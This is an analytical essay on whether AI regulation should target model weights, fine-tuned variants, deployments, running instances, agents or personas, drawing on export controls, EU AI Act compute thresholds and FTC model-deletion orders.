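# Should AI Rules Attach to Model Weights, Running Instances or Personas?

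## What a rule about an AI system can refer to

A law about artificial intelligence needs to define what it governs. A car can usually be identified by its chassis number and a drug by its formula, but an AI assistant is harder to define. It begins as a very large file of numbers, which companies copy, alter, run on many computers at once, and give a name and a manner of speaking. Lawmakers have so far written rules that refer to the file, the finished product and the company behind them. Scholars have begun to ask whether the law should also recognise a single running copy, or the character that users talk to.

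In an invented case, Company A trains a language model. Company B trains it a little further on friendly conversation and writes instructions that make it answer as Mira, a companion that remembers birthdays and asks how work went. One evening Mira is in 10,000 conversations at once. In one of them it tells a user to stop taking a heart medicine, and the user ends up in hospital.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that after a harm like this, the law must first determine which AI did it. Here the answer depends on what counts as an AI. If it is the file that Company A trained, there is one AI, and every other product that runs on that file is the same AI. If the altered file counts separately, Company B's AI did it and Company A's did not. If each running copy counts, there are 10,000 AIs, and one of them went wrong. If the character counts, there is again only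 one AI, Mira, who is present in 10,000 places and is arguably still Mira if Company B swaps in a different model next month. If each computer counts, the number is different again, and it changes during the evening as traffic rises and falls.

All of these counts are correct, but they lead to very different remedies. An order to withdraw "the AI" could mean deleting Company A's file, which would also shut down a translation tool and a coding assistant unrelated to Mira. It could also mean ending the conversation that went wrong, but that conversation is already over.

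### How a service runs one conversation

The counting would be easier if each conversation had a computer to itself. In a large commercial service it doesn't.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file can copy them exactly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download), has 1.6 trillion of them. They were released in two number formats, one with eight bits per number and one with four, according to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), so "the weights" of a single model can be two different files. At eight bits each, the numbers take up about 1.6 terabytes, which is more than one chip can hold in memory, so a service has to split them across many chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model running on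 12 machines with eight graphics chips each, with reading prompts separated from writing replies.

A big provider keeps many such groups of machines. When a user writes to Mira, Company B's software combines Mira's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and sends them to whichever group has room. The model reads this text and builds a store of intermediate results, called the KV cache. It then produces the reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, using the cache at each step. The next message may go to a group in another city, which can rebuild the cache from the text. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) repeats an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which the first step of a conversation runs in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California.

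A conversation can even change machines in the middle of a reply. The system in *ServerlessLLM* (2024) sends only the text, typically tens to hundreds of kilobytes, and the new machine recomputes the store, which would run to gigabytes. *Llumnix* (2024) instead copies the store while the old machine keeps generating the reply. New entries are only added at the end of the store, so very little remains to copy at the switch, and the pause is short. The motive is economic. In measurements for *Mell* (2025), a service that could move conversations between chips handled 23 to 60% more requests than one that could not. These are research systems, but a commercial provider that uses none of them might still spread a conversation across machines by sending each message to a free server.

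Each machine also works on many conversations at once. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller 2025) describes clusters of chips that interweave the computations for many chat responses. The chips that produced Mira's bad advice were probably producing responses for other people in the same second.

Several models can also produce the answers in one conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, describes a product that combines a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, with smaller versions taking over once a user reaches a usage limit. A month later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT might switch models for individual messages in chats on sensitive or emotional topics. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a similar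 arrangement for its newer models. If someone using Claude Opus 5.5 asks for certain kinds of help with virology, the service re-runs the request on the less capable Opus 5 in the same chat and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Automated classifiers also check every request. If Company B worked this way, the sentence about heart medicine could have come from a model that Mira's user never chose.

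The physical machine is a poor target for a rule because each machine serves many conversations, a single conversation passes through many machines, and replacing all of them would ordinarily leave Mira's behaviour unchanged. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on three families of chip and offers it on three companies' clouds.

The machine that runs a model can sometimes affect the quality of its answers. In August and September 2025, a set of infrastructure faults degraded Claude's answers. The software news site InfoQ (2025) reports that one came from misconfigured servers with Google's TPU chips and another from a bug in the compiler for those chips, while a routing error affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. People using the same weights got better or worse answers depending on which servers handled their requests. So a record of which machine did the work can be useful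 evidence after something goes wrong, although it doesn't identify the AI.

### The units, from file to character

Company B's altered file is a *fine-tuned variant*, a model made by training existing weights further, usually with far less computing than the original training. Sometimes the extra training leaves the original file unchanged and produces a small add-on, called an adapter, which the service attaches when it runs the model.

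A *deployment* is a model used in a product, together with its tools, filters, users and *system prompt*. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives the model before a user's messages. Mira's app is one deployment. If Company B also sold a maths tutor running on the same variant, that would be another deployment.

An *instance* is a model running on one conversation or task, whichever machines do the computing. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* recounts a good argument from Chalmers that instances are real even when spread across many machines. An Amazon shopping cart also exists on hardware around the world, and nobody doubts that the cart exists. Strictly, a chat that switches models contains more than one instance, and Chalmers calls the linked sequence of instances a thread.

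An *agent* is a deployment that pursues a task over many steps with tools, sometimes by starting further instances. Agents make counting much harder. Arbel and colleagues imagine a phone owner in 2030 who lets Claude speed up the home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, some of them consult a service that runs on a GPT model, and a cluster of cheap open-source agents probes the router. Three months later, the FBI comes to ask about a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the Claude that approved the connection. The Claudes alone could count as one actor or 18. Such a swarm is plausible, since the developer of Kimi K2.5, cited in the article, advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents for that model.

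A *persona* is a recognisable character that a model adopts, with stable traits. Mira's traits come partly from Company B's fine-tuning and partly from its prompt. Philosophers disagree about which of these units, if any, could have a mind, but a legislature can choose among them without resolving that question.

The units also differ in how people copy, change and end them.

| Unit | In the Mira case | To copy it | To change it | To end it |
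|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One file from Company A | Copy the file | Train further, which makes a variant | Delete every copy, which is hopeless after a public release |
| Fine-tuned variant | One file, or an adapter, from Company B | Copy the file or the adapter | Train again or swap the adapter | Delete it; Company A's original survives |
| Deployment | One app | Set up the same model, prompt, tools and filters elsewhere | Edit any of those parts, without retraining | Switch off the service |
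| Instance | 10,000 | Give the same transcript to another running copy | Send a message | Close the conversation, though a saved transcript allows a restart |
| Agent | None, until Company B gives Mira tools and tasks | Start another with the same task and memory | Alter its task, tools or memory | Stop it and everything it started |
| Persona | One character | Reuse the description with another model | Rewrite the description or retrain the model | Hard to say: users may rebuild it from old chats |

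Ending one of these rarely ends the others. Company B can close the app but keep the variant, and later bring Mira back under another name. If Company A published its weights, it can delete only its own copies.

### Where the legal definitions blur

Existing rules mostly use two words for all this, "model" and "system", and use them loosely. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents, along with 37 academic papers selected from 896 they screened. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". Most of the official definitions derive from documents by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The wording of those documents has shaped the EU's AI Act, international ISO standards and the risk framework of the US standards agency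 NIST.

The OECD's use of the term "model" has changed. In 2019 it described a model as a representation of the outside world that a system could consult. In 2022 it expanded the term to include the logic that turns inputs into outputs. Its 2024 memorandum describes a model in five different ways, including as a component of a system, a representation, and an input-output function.

That did little harm in a memorandum that expressly left liability aside, but it does more in a statute. The EU's AI Act gives one set of duties to providers of general-purpose models and another to providers of high-risk systems. According to its recitals, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. Yet Sun and colleagues complain that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers never clearly define a model. *California SB 53* (2025) defines an "artificial intelligence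 model" as "an engineered or machine-based system", which removes the distinction between models and systems that the EU relies on.

Sun and colleagues propose a narrower meaning, in which a model consists of its trained parameters (its weights) and its architecture, the exact specification of how a computer uses them. A system is one or more models plus an interface with the outside world and the configuration that joins the parts. The test for any component is whether it consists of trained parameters. Company A's weights do, and so does Company B's adapter, which adjusts the weights and does nothing alone. The system prompt, the temperature setting (which controls how random the choice of words is) and any database from which the model looks things up all fall outside the model. Agents, with their memory and tools, are systems.

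This line is workable and would help with many contracts, but it is unclear in places. In one of the paper's tables, a safety filter that contains trained parameters is part of the model "in some cases", while the discussion of EU law puts filters in the system. Companies also label their documents inconsistently. OpenAI moved from "Model Card" to "System Card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic did so with Claude 3.7, but Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filters. The paper leaves open how much change makes a new model and whether an agent's tools belong to the system.

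The larger problem is that two terms can't cover six units. Mira's persona falls partly under each term, since part of it is in the fine-tuning and part is in the prompt. The conversation that went wrong falls under neither, because on these definitions a user's messages and the model's intermediate calculations pass through a system but are not part of it.

### The target and the duty-bearer

The *target* of a rule is the thing whose properties decide whether the rule applies. The *duty-bearer* is the person or organisation that must comply and can be penalised. Weights can be a target but not a duty-bearer, because they can't file a report or pay a fine. A rule about weights therefore binds a person or organisation, usually the *developer*, which trains or releases the model, or the *deployer*, which puts it to use.

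California's law places duties on companies based on a property of the models they develop. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes it as regulating companies that develop models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. The threshold is an amount of *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

New York's RAISE Act now refers to both companies and models. It places additional obligations on "large frontier developers", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment defines that group by revenue instead of compute. Whether those obligations apply therefore depends partly on a company's revenue, so the company is part of what the rule targets as well as the party that must comply. The findings in the amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, still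 refer to developers taking due care with "frontier models".

Separating the two ideas also makes court cases easier to read. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. By the account of Sun and colleagues, the defendants argued that the ability to write explicit text belonged to the language model they had plugged in, which another company had made. The court looked at what the two had done around the model: their changes to the system prompts, the safety settings, the design of the interaction. It treated the deployment as the target and the people who built it as the duty-bearers. (They have appealed.)

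In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted the ChatGPT service, although its complaint was partly about personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user controls, and did not say publicly whether it had removed the disputed data from the model. Because OpenAI both trained the model and ran the service, the order reached a company able to act on the complaint. If one firm had trained the model and another had run the service, the order could have fallen on a firm with no power over the training. A US settlement with the facial-recognition company Clearview AI deliberately separated the layers, limiting who could use the company's database of faceprints but not restricting sales of its matching algorithm.

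In all these cases, a human or an ordinary company bears the duty. Some scholars would also let an entity run by AI systems bear duties itself. For this reason, Arbel and colleagues want the law to distinguish agents by their goals ("thick" identity) as well as tie each act to a responsible human ("thin" identity).

### Three tests for a target

The first test of a rule's target is whether the harmful behaviour depends on it. If Mira would have given the same advice under any prompt, a rule about the weights addresses the cause. If the advice came from an instruction to agree with users whatever they say, a rule about Company A's weights file misses the cause, and the same file may be harmless in ten other products.

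The second is whether anyone can list the target in advance. Licences, registers and safety tests before release all need a target that exists, and stays roughly the same, before the harm occurs. Large developers and their biggest models are few enough to list. Mira's 10,000 conversations would be hard to register because they begin and end within a single evening.

Liability and incident reports depend more on the third test, whether an investigator can trace the harm back to the target. The user in hospital probably has a screenshot showing the name Mira and possibly the name of Company B. Products differ in whether they show which model wrote the sentence. Anthropic labels the reply when a chat falls back to another model. According to the post that Willison reproduces, ChatGPT will name the active model when a user asks. An app like Mira might do neither.

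## The case for rules on weights, and what export controls show

Company A's file is the easiest unit in the Mira case for a regulator to find before anything goes wrong. In January 2025 the US government wrote an export control for such files, which it never enforced and removed in November 2026. The text is still useful because officials had to define weights exactly enough for an exporter to know whether a particular file needed a licence.

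The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, gave its reasons for controlling model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* rule (2025). The first is that the most advanced weights are hard to produce, because training them takes thousands of specialised chips and several months or more. A hostile government that obtained everything except the weights would have a program that produced nonsense. A model's architecture and surrounding code are often public, and where they aren't, a rival can reverse-engineer them more easily than it can train new weights.

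The cost also keeps the number of holders small. Developers already guard their best weights for commercial reasons, so a security rule mostly requires more of what they already do. A company can keep the weights on guarded machines while millions of people use the model, but it can't guard a persona in the same way, because anyone who has talked to Mira for a week could write a fair description of her.

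A thief who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping someone make a chemical weapon. Anyone with Company A's file can write any system prompt, leave out every filter and run as many instances as their machines allow. A rule about Mira's app or character would not constrain them, because they don't need to use either. The file also can't be taken back. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation obtaining an advanced model's weights and with them "permanent access to the full range of capabilities of that model".

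### The January 2025 control, step by step

BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology that may need an export licence. The 2025 rule added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, which covers the parameters of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule defined a parameter as "any value learned during training", so the entry covered weights but not prompts, filters or tools. California's law later adopted the same threshold.

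A technical note explained how to count the operations, using a very simple network with N weights. Passing one piece of data forward through it takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations, and working backwards to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. By that formula, a language model with 500 billion weights, all used for every token, would reach 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion tokens. Later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

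BIS accepted that computing is only a proxy for what a model can do and offered to consider better measures. The proxy's advantage is that developers set a compute budget before training begins, so they already know whether the finished weights will need a licence, which they could not learn by testing a model that doesn't exist yet. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weights below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable models.

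Anyone who wanted to send weights above the threshold to another country, or transfer them within a foreign country, needed a licence, whatever the destination. Under the operative text, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners, which included Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The preamble set out a presumption of approval for listed destinations.

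Many transfers to the partners would not have needed an application. A licence exception let companies with headquarters in the listed places receive the weights and keep them almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Their storage had to meet security conditions. A Japanese company could have put the file in its data centre in Chile without a licence, while a Chilean company would have faced a presumption of denial for the same file. So even this control depended partly on where the recipient had its headquarters.

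The control covered transfers of a model's weights but not use of the model from abroad. Company A could keep its weights in Virginia and answer a question from Santiago without exporting anything the rule covered, but it needed a licence or an exception to copy the weights to a server in Santiago for faster replies. BIS added no restriction on apps or on application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. It wanted foreign users to be able to use the best models without having the weights.

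The rule exempted published weights and versions of them with a limited amount of further training. It also exempted closed models too weak to be worth stealing, defined as those trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model. An exporter could classify its own model using official guidance or ask BIS to do it. This second exemption would have raised the effective threshold as published models improved, whoever published them, so a strong release from a Chinese company could have freed an American company's closed weights from control.

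The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States. It treated a data centre as a plant and the weights as its product, so if a major component of the plant, such as its chips or servers, was subject to US export rules, the weights were too. For example, a Brazilian company that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in São Paulo would have needed a licence from Washington to copy the weights to its own data centre in Chile. Its application would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule would still have covered the weights if the company had compressed them into fewer bits or trained them further on other chips. Under the guidance, an American cloud company that rented out chips to train such a model for a customer from outside the 19 places was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to take the weights abroad.

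The storage conditions show that a rule about a file can impose detailed physical requirements. Data centres had to meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" security standard, and an outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used.

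To guard against slow leaks, one condition required the operator to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, and to limit how fast data came out. An interface fast enough to leak the whole file in six months or less had to be a narrow, well-defined API. For a file of 1.6 terabytes, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro at eight bits per number, that threshold is about 100 kilobytes a second. A large chat service can easily send out text faster than that, so it would have had to meet the API requirement.

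### Repeal before first use

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody ever had to obey the control on weights.

The worldwide licence requirement under 4E091 was not formally repealed for another 18 months, but officials had instructions to ignore it in the meantime. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Commerce told GAO that the repeal had only begun and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and argued that the decision not to enforce it was a matter of internal discretion. GAO agreed that the repeal was not final, but found that the blanket refusal to enforce was itself a rule, because it applied to everyone and suspended their obligations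 in practice. Commerce therefore had to submit it to both houses of Congress.

This history is weak evidence about whether rules should target weights. Commerce called the policies behind the whole rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and industry and allied governments protested its overall impact, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Much of the rule concerned chips. There is also no record of whether the control would have kept any weights from the wrong people, because it never operated.

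### The November 2026 rule moves the target to computing

On 19 November 2026 a new rule removed 4E091 and addressed a different problem, which was that export rules covered selling chips but not renting them out. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But in a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS held that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips for a building in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chips from the building's owner. In its announcement of the new rule (2026), BIS said the purpose was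 to close this route.

The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers of advanced chips anywhere in the world. A licence is required when the supplier knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

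That is much less computing than the old control targeted. Hardware at the threshold, running nonstop at peak speed with 16-bit numbers, would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. A customer above the threshold might be training a smaller model or running a finished one for many users.

Morrison Foerster describe several provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network as a unified whole count as a single data centre. A later change of use can trigger the licence requirement, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

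The rule now applies to shipments of chips, together with the amount of computing a data centre provides and where its customers are headquartered. The threshold is the same whether a customer runs its own weights, published weights or stolen ones. Whoever supplies or transfers the chips must comply, though in practice the data centre's owner also has to know its customers. The rule does not make rental an export. Wiley reads it as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely abandoning it.

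One advantage of controlling chips rather than weights is that chips can't be copied. A government can also tighten or relax chip controls product by product. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain exports of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. If BIS had allowed the export of a set of weights, it could not have reversed that decision a year later, because the weights could already have been copied.

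### China's draft

China has moved towards controlling models just as the United States has stopped. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. BIS drew a similar line in 2025. Under the draft, a Chinese developer could serve a customer in Jakarta from Shanghai, but would need permission to install a restricted model there.

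BIS left developers free to publish any weights, whereas the Chinese draft would require a simplified form of licensing for exports through open-source release. The draft exempts technology that is already public, but the state would keep some control over future releases. ChinaTalk (2026), in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, adds that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

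| | US entry 4E091 | US remote access rule | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Closed weights trained with 10^26 operations or more, and the recipient's headquarters | Advanced chips for data centres that serve large customers from China and other listed countries | 23 listed technologies, some involving models |
| Duty-bearer | Whoever exports or transfers the weights | Whoever exports or transfers the chips | The exporter |
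| Published weights | Exempt | Make no difference to the threshold | Exempt if already public; simplified licensing for open-source exports |
| Status in December 2026 | Removed without ever being enforced | In force since 19 November 2026 | Draft, with advance registration in the meantime |

### Ways round a control on weights

Because 4E091 exempted published weights, Company A would have needed a licence to give its weights to one bank in Chile, but it could have posted them on the internet for everyone, including the terrorist organisation in BIS's example. In AGORA's copy of the rule, the security conditions for data centres also exempt "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". If the danger lies in the file, it is hard to see why the law should apply only to unpublished weights.

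In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Open models also let small research groups study safety, and let small companies build products that need expertise the leading AI developers lack. By BIS's account, small developers using open models had built many of the best foreign-language translation apps. BIS thought these benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, and it promised to keep monitoring the situation.

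This answer depends on the gap between closed and open models. If the best open model is two years behind, a control on closed weights gives governments and companies two years to prepare for each new ability, but if the gap is three months, they get only that long. BIS seems to have understood this, since its second exemption would have exempted closed models from control as open ones caught up. A control built this way can only give people time to prepare, and how much time depends partly on foreign developers who publish their weights.

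*Distillation* means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), which passes on abilities without copying weights. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to train six smaller models from the open Qwen and Llama families. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it broke no one's rules, but the example shows how little data distillation can need. If each example ran to ten kilobytes, the set would total eight gigabytes. An interface slow enough to take six months to leak a 1.6-terabyte weight file could output the same set in about a day.

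BIS anticipated distillation and changed how operations were counted to cover it. Suppose a teacher with secret weights took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and its student took only 10^24, a fifth of them spent training on unpublished answers from the teacher. Because that share was above ten per cent, the exporter had to add the operations used to produce the answers and to train the teacher. The student then counted as a model above 2 × 10^26 operations, although its own training used a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. Using several secret teachers didn't avoid the rule, because the largest of them still counted.

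This would have covered a company that tried to export a distilled copy of its own controlled model. It would have done much less about a developer in Beijing that collected answers through an API, because the answers are text and sending them abroad was not an export of weights. A model trained on those answers might have fallen under US jurisdiction if the developer used covered chips, but BIS would first have had to find out how it was trained. Publishing that model's weights would have taken them outside the control.

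A defender of weight controls can reply that distillation is slower and less certain than stealing the weights. The student's developer still needs chips, a decent model to start from and many well-chosen questions, and it gets only the abilities those questions bring out. The provider may also notice the questions and close the accounts. This reply seems right, and the 2025 security conditions did require data centres to log API use. But detecting distillation this way depends on monitoring how people use a service, and a rule that requires such monitoring is a rule about the deployment.

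Ordinary remote access raises a similar problem. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may need only a good answer from an American server, and 4E091 would not have prevented that. The best reply is that a remote user depends on the provider. Company A can refuse a request, keep a record of it, add a filter later or cut the user off. It can do none of this to someone who has the file. Keeping the weights in the United States therefore preserves the power to impose other rules, but does not itself prevent misuse of the service. This reply is less convincing when customers rent computing capacity to train or run their own models, because the owner of the chips may never see what they are doing. The November 2026 rule applies to cases of this kind that a control on American weights could not cover.

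### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have also applied remedies to weights, by ordering companies to destroy models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did this in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The order required the company to delete those photos and any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

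Deleting only the data would have left Everalbum with most of the benefit, since its models were already trained on it. In 2022 the FTC applied the same reasoning to WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. The company had to delete data it had collected from children under 13 without proper parental consent, destroy any algorithms derived from the data, and pay $1.5 million.

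In both cases the company did something wrong in making the model, and this remedy fits that kind of wrong best. Every product that runs on a model benefits from the data used to build it, so if the company should never have used that data, withdrawing one app isn't enough. The remedy fits the Mira case less well if Company B's instructions produced the advice about heart medicine, because deleting Company A's file would leave those instructions intact. Deleting Company B's variant would make more sense if that company's training on friendly conversation had taught the model to agree with whatever users said.

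The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, covered both the use of facial recognition and the algorithms themselves. The FTC alleged that the chain's careless use of the technology in its shops had led to customers being wrongly flagged as shoplifters. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to do the same, which addresses a weakness of every deletion order: the company may not hold the only copy. This can work when the other holders are a few known business partners, but a developer that has published its weights has no list of the people it would need to tell.

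## When a fine-tuned model counts as a new model

A regulator that licenses, registers or withdraws Company A's model has to decide whether Company B's altered copy is still that model. If only exact copies counted as the same model, anyone could escape the rule by changing a single weight. But a student who spent a weekend fine-tuning a published model to write better Welsh would face the same paperwork as the company that trained it if every altered copy counted as new. A rule about models therefore has to define how much change makes a new model and who is responsible for it.

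Most existing tests use training compute. They set different thresholds and measure them against different things, so it helps to apply them all to one hypothetical case.

Suppose that Company A's model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. That is enough to train a model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens, by the 6ND formula. Company A has published the weights, and two companies train them further. Company B spends 10^24 operations on Mira, enough for about 330 billion tokens. Company C spends 3.5 × 10^25, enough for nearly 12 trillion tokens, on an assistant for scientists and programmers. Both keep their altered weights secret. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, Company B's training costs about $1.1 million and Company C's about $40 million.

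### The European one-third test

According to the recitals of the EU's AI Act, a developer can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act has no test for when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the result, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicator is whether the modification used more than "a third of the training compute of the original model".

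A third of Company A's training compute is 4 × 10^25 operations, so both companies fall below the line. This is a strange result for Company C, which doesn't become a model provider because it spent its 3.5 × 10^25 operations modifying a larger model. If it had used the same compute to train its own model, that model would have been well above the 10^25 operations at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

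The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing. A fixed limit would therefore catch a modest change to a huge model and miss a drastic change to a small one. The drawback is that the amount of computing modifiers can use before their version counts as a new model is greatest for the largest models, which are the most likely to be dangerous.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't reasonably estimate it, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22. Company A's model is in the systemic-risk class, so Company B is still below the cutoff, but Company C now exceeds it tenfold. Whether Company C is a provider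 could therefore depend on whether Company A disclosed its compute.

Even a careful estimate could change the answer. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. If Company C estimated Company A's training compute at 10^26 operations, the estimate would be within that margin, but the threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10^25 and Company C would be over it.

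As a provider, Company C would have to notify the Commission, evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Its documentation would have to cover only the modification and the data used for it.

The one-third test applies only to companies other than the original developer. If Company A, the original developer, spent 3.5 × 10^25 operations on further training, or ten times as much, the Commission would regard the result as the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the final version made this explicit. So whether the same training on the same file results in a new model can depend on who does it.

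That is a sensible way to assign duties, though it would be a poor theory of what a model is. Company A must already assess and reduce systemic risk throughout its model's life, so its own updates don't leave a gap in responsibility, but one opens when somebody else takes over the file. The test determines when the law needs to give someone else duties too, although it looks like a test of whether the thing being regulated has changed.

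It can also be unclear who modified the model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without handing over the weights. The Commission would decide such cases one by one, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. If Company B had made Mira that way, Company A might count as having modified the model.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* predicts that modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". This year, CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* described newer answers, in which obligations can change with the level of modification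 and with operational control over the resulting system. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's plans. Changing those thresholds would also change the fallback figures, because each fallback figure is a third of one of the thresholds.

### The American numbers

The export control that BIS removed in November had its own test for whether a variant counted as a new model, which treated open and closed models differently. If a closed model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, any variant of it stayed under control, however small the change, because the original training counted towards the variant's total. A variant of a model with published weights was exempt, like the original, even if its maker didn't publish it, unless the further training was very large.

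The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or "25 percent of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", "whichever is higher". A modifier therefore had to exceed both figures to end the exemption. Summaries can easily omit "whichever is higher", but without those words, exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 operations would always have been enough.

Company B is far below the limit. Company C's status depends on what the 25% refers to. If it means a quarter of Company A's original training, the limit is 3 × 10^25 operations, and Company C would have needed a licence to export its weights. But the note that defines "operations" includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. On that reading, the total is 1.55 × 10^26, the limit is about 3.9 × 10^25, and Company C is exempt.

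If the original training is *b* and the modification is *m*, the second reading requires *m* to be more than a quarter of *b* + *m*, which is the same as more than a third of *b*. This matches the threshold the Commission set, whereas the first reading lowers it to a quarter of *b*.

In AGORA's copy, another part of the rule limited fine-tuning by approved data-centre operators to 25% of the training operations "of the original AI model". This wording might suggest that BIS had the original training in mind throughout the rule, or equally that it wrote "original" only where it meant it, but nobody ever had to decide which reading was right.

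California's legislature set fixed thresholds in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Fine-tuning one of them with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced a new covered model, and Company C's assistant would have qualified as one.

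Mira would have been a "covered model derivative". This category included unmodified copies, lightly fine-tuned copies, copies modified after training in ways other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The category is useful because it lets a law recognise that Mira comes from Company A's model without treating the two as identical or unrelated.

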